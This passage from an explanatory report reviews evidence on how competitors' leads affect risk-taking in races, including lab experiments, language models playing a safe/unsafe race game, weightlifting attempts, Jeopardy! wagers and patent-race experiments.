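A player certain to win has more to lose. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice adds nearly 7 percentage points to the chance of a setback. The winner has about 110 units at stake, so the expected loss from that choice is about 7 units, while the gain is only 1.4. At a maximum risk of 10%, the expected loss and the gain are almost equal. A player who wanted only to earn the most would therefore tend to play safe when well ahead and choose Unsafe when hopelessly behind, at least in the two groups with higher risk.

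When the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, a player could even do better by losing. If both players choose Unsafe in all nine rounds, they tie and each expects to keep only 6.8 units. A player who instead chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps 16.6 units.

The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that leaders avoid risk, as they do in the models where players choose variance. It can't show whether a laggard gambles only at middle-sized gaps. In the earlier illustration, a laggard stops gambling when the gap is too large because an accident would harm it even if it was going to lose, and the experiment has no such harm. The analysis also assumes that every extra step of lead has the same effect, so it could not detect risk-taking that rises and then falls as the gap grows.

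The experiment also does not test the race modeled by Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard deploys a technology it understands less well than the leader does. In the experiment, choosing Unsafe carried the same risk for every player in a group, wherever they were in the race.

### Copying the rival's last move

In the main analysis, the rival's previous choice predicted Unsafe play better than position did. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would rise to 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. The method planned in advance gives a smaller increase, to 57%, which is not quite statistically significant.

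This matters for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which a leader slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. The participants did tend to show restraint when their rivals had. However, a rival's Unsafe choice threatened only their chance of winning, not their safety, and they had no safety threshold to wait for. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a longer lead makes a leader less willing to wait.

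Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which each player follows one of four rules. A player can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Players gradually switch to rules that earn more. None of the rules depends on position, yet the model roughly reproduces how often the three groups chose Unsafe.

The model needs a lot of random behaviour to match what participants did. If its players reliably switch to the more successful rules, almost all of them choose Safe when the maximum risk is 90%, whereas the real participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. A model of a race between perfectly calculating players may therefore exaggerate how sharply behaviour changes with risk.

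### The same race played by language models

Pham and colleagues ran the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They then trained one program for each model, and one for the human participants, to predict Unsafe choices from five facts about the race. The last two columns show how much these predictions relied on the gap and on the rival's previous choice.

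| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Reliance on the gap | Reliance on rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |

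GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did but, judging by the predictions, for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies did this, so the rival's last choice only indicated the level of risk. Predictions of people's choices were only slightly better than guessing (54% against 50% when both kinds of choice count equally), so much of what people did in the race remains unexplained.

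The language models also varied less than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, human participants appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones. A simulation using copies of one model can easily miss the mix of cautious and reckless competitors that may exist among companies run by varied people.

In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the company executive's attitude to risk. This changed the apparent effect of position for GPT-5-nano:

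| Description of the executive | Unsafe when leading or tied for the lead | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Intermediate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description, GPT-5-nano took more risk when behind, but with a risk-seeking description it took more risk when ahead. Pham and colleagues point out that this reversal may come from the same problem as in the human data, since a model that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to become the leader. With no description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time in every position.

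It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results do not show how a lead affects caution in general, because the effect varied with the model and with how the prompt described the player.

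### Weightlifters take the most risk just behind the leaders

Professional sport provides far more data on larger fields of competitors. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 41,550 lifts attempted by 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

A weightlifter makes six attempts, three in each of two types of lift, and announces the weight before each one. The best successful lift of each type counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score but is more likely to end in failure, so researchers can use the announcement to see how much risk the athlete has chosen, whereas they could not separate a risky choice from bad luck if they saw only the results.

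Genakos and Pagliero compared the weights that the same athlete chose at different ranks within the same competition, adjusting for the previous attempt. The table shows how much more weight athletes chose at each rank than an athlete in first place.

| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight attempted |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0 kg |
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
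| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Risk-taking rises from first place to sixth and then falls. Athletes' earlier attempts affect both their rank and the weight they choose next, and correcting for this makes the peak sharper. With the correction, athletes in sixth place attempt at least 1.8 kg more than those in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth place, athletes no longer take more risk than the leader.

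The extra risk is modest. Each additional kilogram reduces the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so an extra 1.8 kg reduces it by about 2 points. Prizes also affect how risk-taking varies with rank. Neighbouring ranks differ most between first and second place, and between third place and fourth, which just misses a medal.

An athlete in sixth place may be close to the leader or far behind, so rank is not the same as a capability gap. Genakos and Pagliero therefore also looked at the distances between athletes in kilograms. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those close to the rival above and far from the one below attempted 1.2 kg more, while those far from the rival above and close to the one below attempted 1.2 kg less. These comparisons rest on a small part of the data, because athletes had close rivals both above and below in 90% of cases.

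The weightlifting results are the best evidence here that competitors gamble most at middle-sized gaps. Risk-taking first rises as the gap grows, which fits Anderson and Cabral's model, in which laggards gamble and leaders play safe. But it falls at larger gaps, whereas laggards in their model keep gambling however far behind they are. The fall fits better with the illustration in which gambling has a downside and is worthwhile only if it gives a reasonable chance of catching up. For a weightlifter, the downside is the risk of failing a lift when a lighter weight would have been safe. A failed lift harms nobody else, so the data do not show whether fear of a shared disaster would have the same effect.

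Leaders were also more likely to fail. At the same weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Even when attempting 1.8 kg more in sixth place, the athlete was still about 8 points more likely to succeed. Genakos and Pagliero found that tiredness did not explain the difference and suggest that leaders perform worse under pressure. In the race models, choosing a safer option always lowers a leader's risk. If developers also make more mistakes under pressure, those mistakes could cancel some of that reduction.

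### Champions who bet too much to stay ahead

Contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* choose how much to risk before the final question, when each bets part or all of their winnings on answering it correctly. According to The Point, the standard advice for the leader is to bet just enough to stay ahead if the second-place player bets everything and both answer correctly.

Suppose the leader has $20,000. If the second player has $18,000 and could double it to $36,000, the leader needs to bet $16,001. If the second player has $14,000, the leader needs to bet only $8,001, and if the second player has less than $10,000, the leader is certain to win without betting. A leader following this advice takes less risk as its lead grows, much as in the baseline result.

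In *The Liability of Leading*, Boyle and Shapira (2012) found that leaders in the show's Tournament of Champions were less careful and tended to take excessive risks to keep their position. They argue that leaders concentrated on the result they hoped for, while players behind them also paid attention to what they needed to avoid being knocked out. Shapira told HuffPost Canada (2011) that people in this position "focus on what they have right now".

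The tournament is evidence against the assumption that leaders always protect a lead by playing safe. It does not show that leaders take more risk when further ahead, so it doesn't confirm Fudenberg and Koh's result that a leader can become less cautious as its lead grows. The reasons for taking risk also differ, because their leader races when racing is more profitable, whereas the quiz champions took more risk than was good for them.

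Mistakes of this kind may be less common in simpler situations. Metrick (1995) found in *A Natural Experiment in "Jeopardy!"*, an earlier study of the regular show, that most players bet rationally but made more mistakes when the betting problem was more complex. How the problem was presented also affected their bets. An AI developer's choices are far more complex than a bet on one question, so it may be risky to assume that a leader will use its lead well.

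### Laggards who keep trying

The safety of a large lead also depends on whether the laggard gives up. Experiments on patent races address this, although they measure players' investment rather than the danger they accept.

*Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader invests more than the laggard and both invest more as the gap narrows. The results gave the model only limited support. Leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. Nor did laggards nearly stop competing when the gap widened. Level players invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so this may have had little to do with being level.

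The newer experiment mentioned earlier, Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, fits the theory better because its leaders worked harder than its laggards. Participants worked hardest when they were level. Kassab and Xie also gave some players a head start. Those who started behind were less likely to win, so the early gap had a lasting effect.

The two experiments differ on how quickly laggards give up. If real laggards behave like Zizzo's participants, a leader would still face competition at gaps where, in theory, its rival has almost stopped trying. The leader would then need a larger lead than the theory predicts before it could safely slow down.
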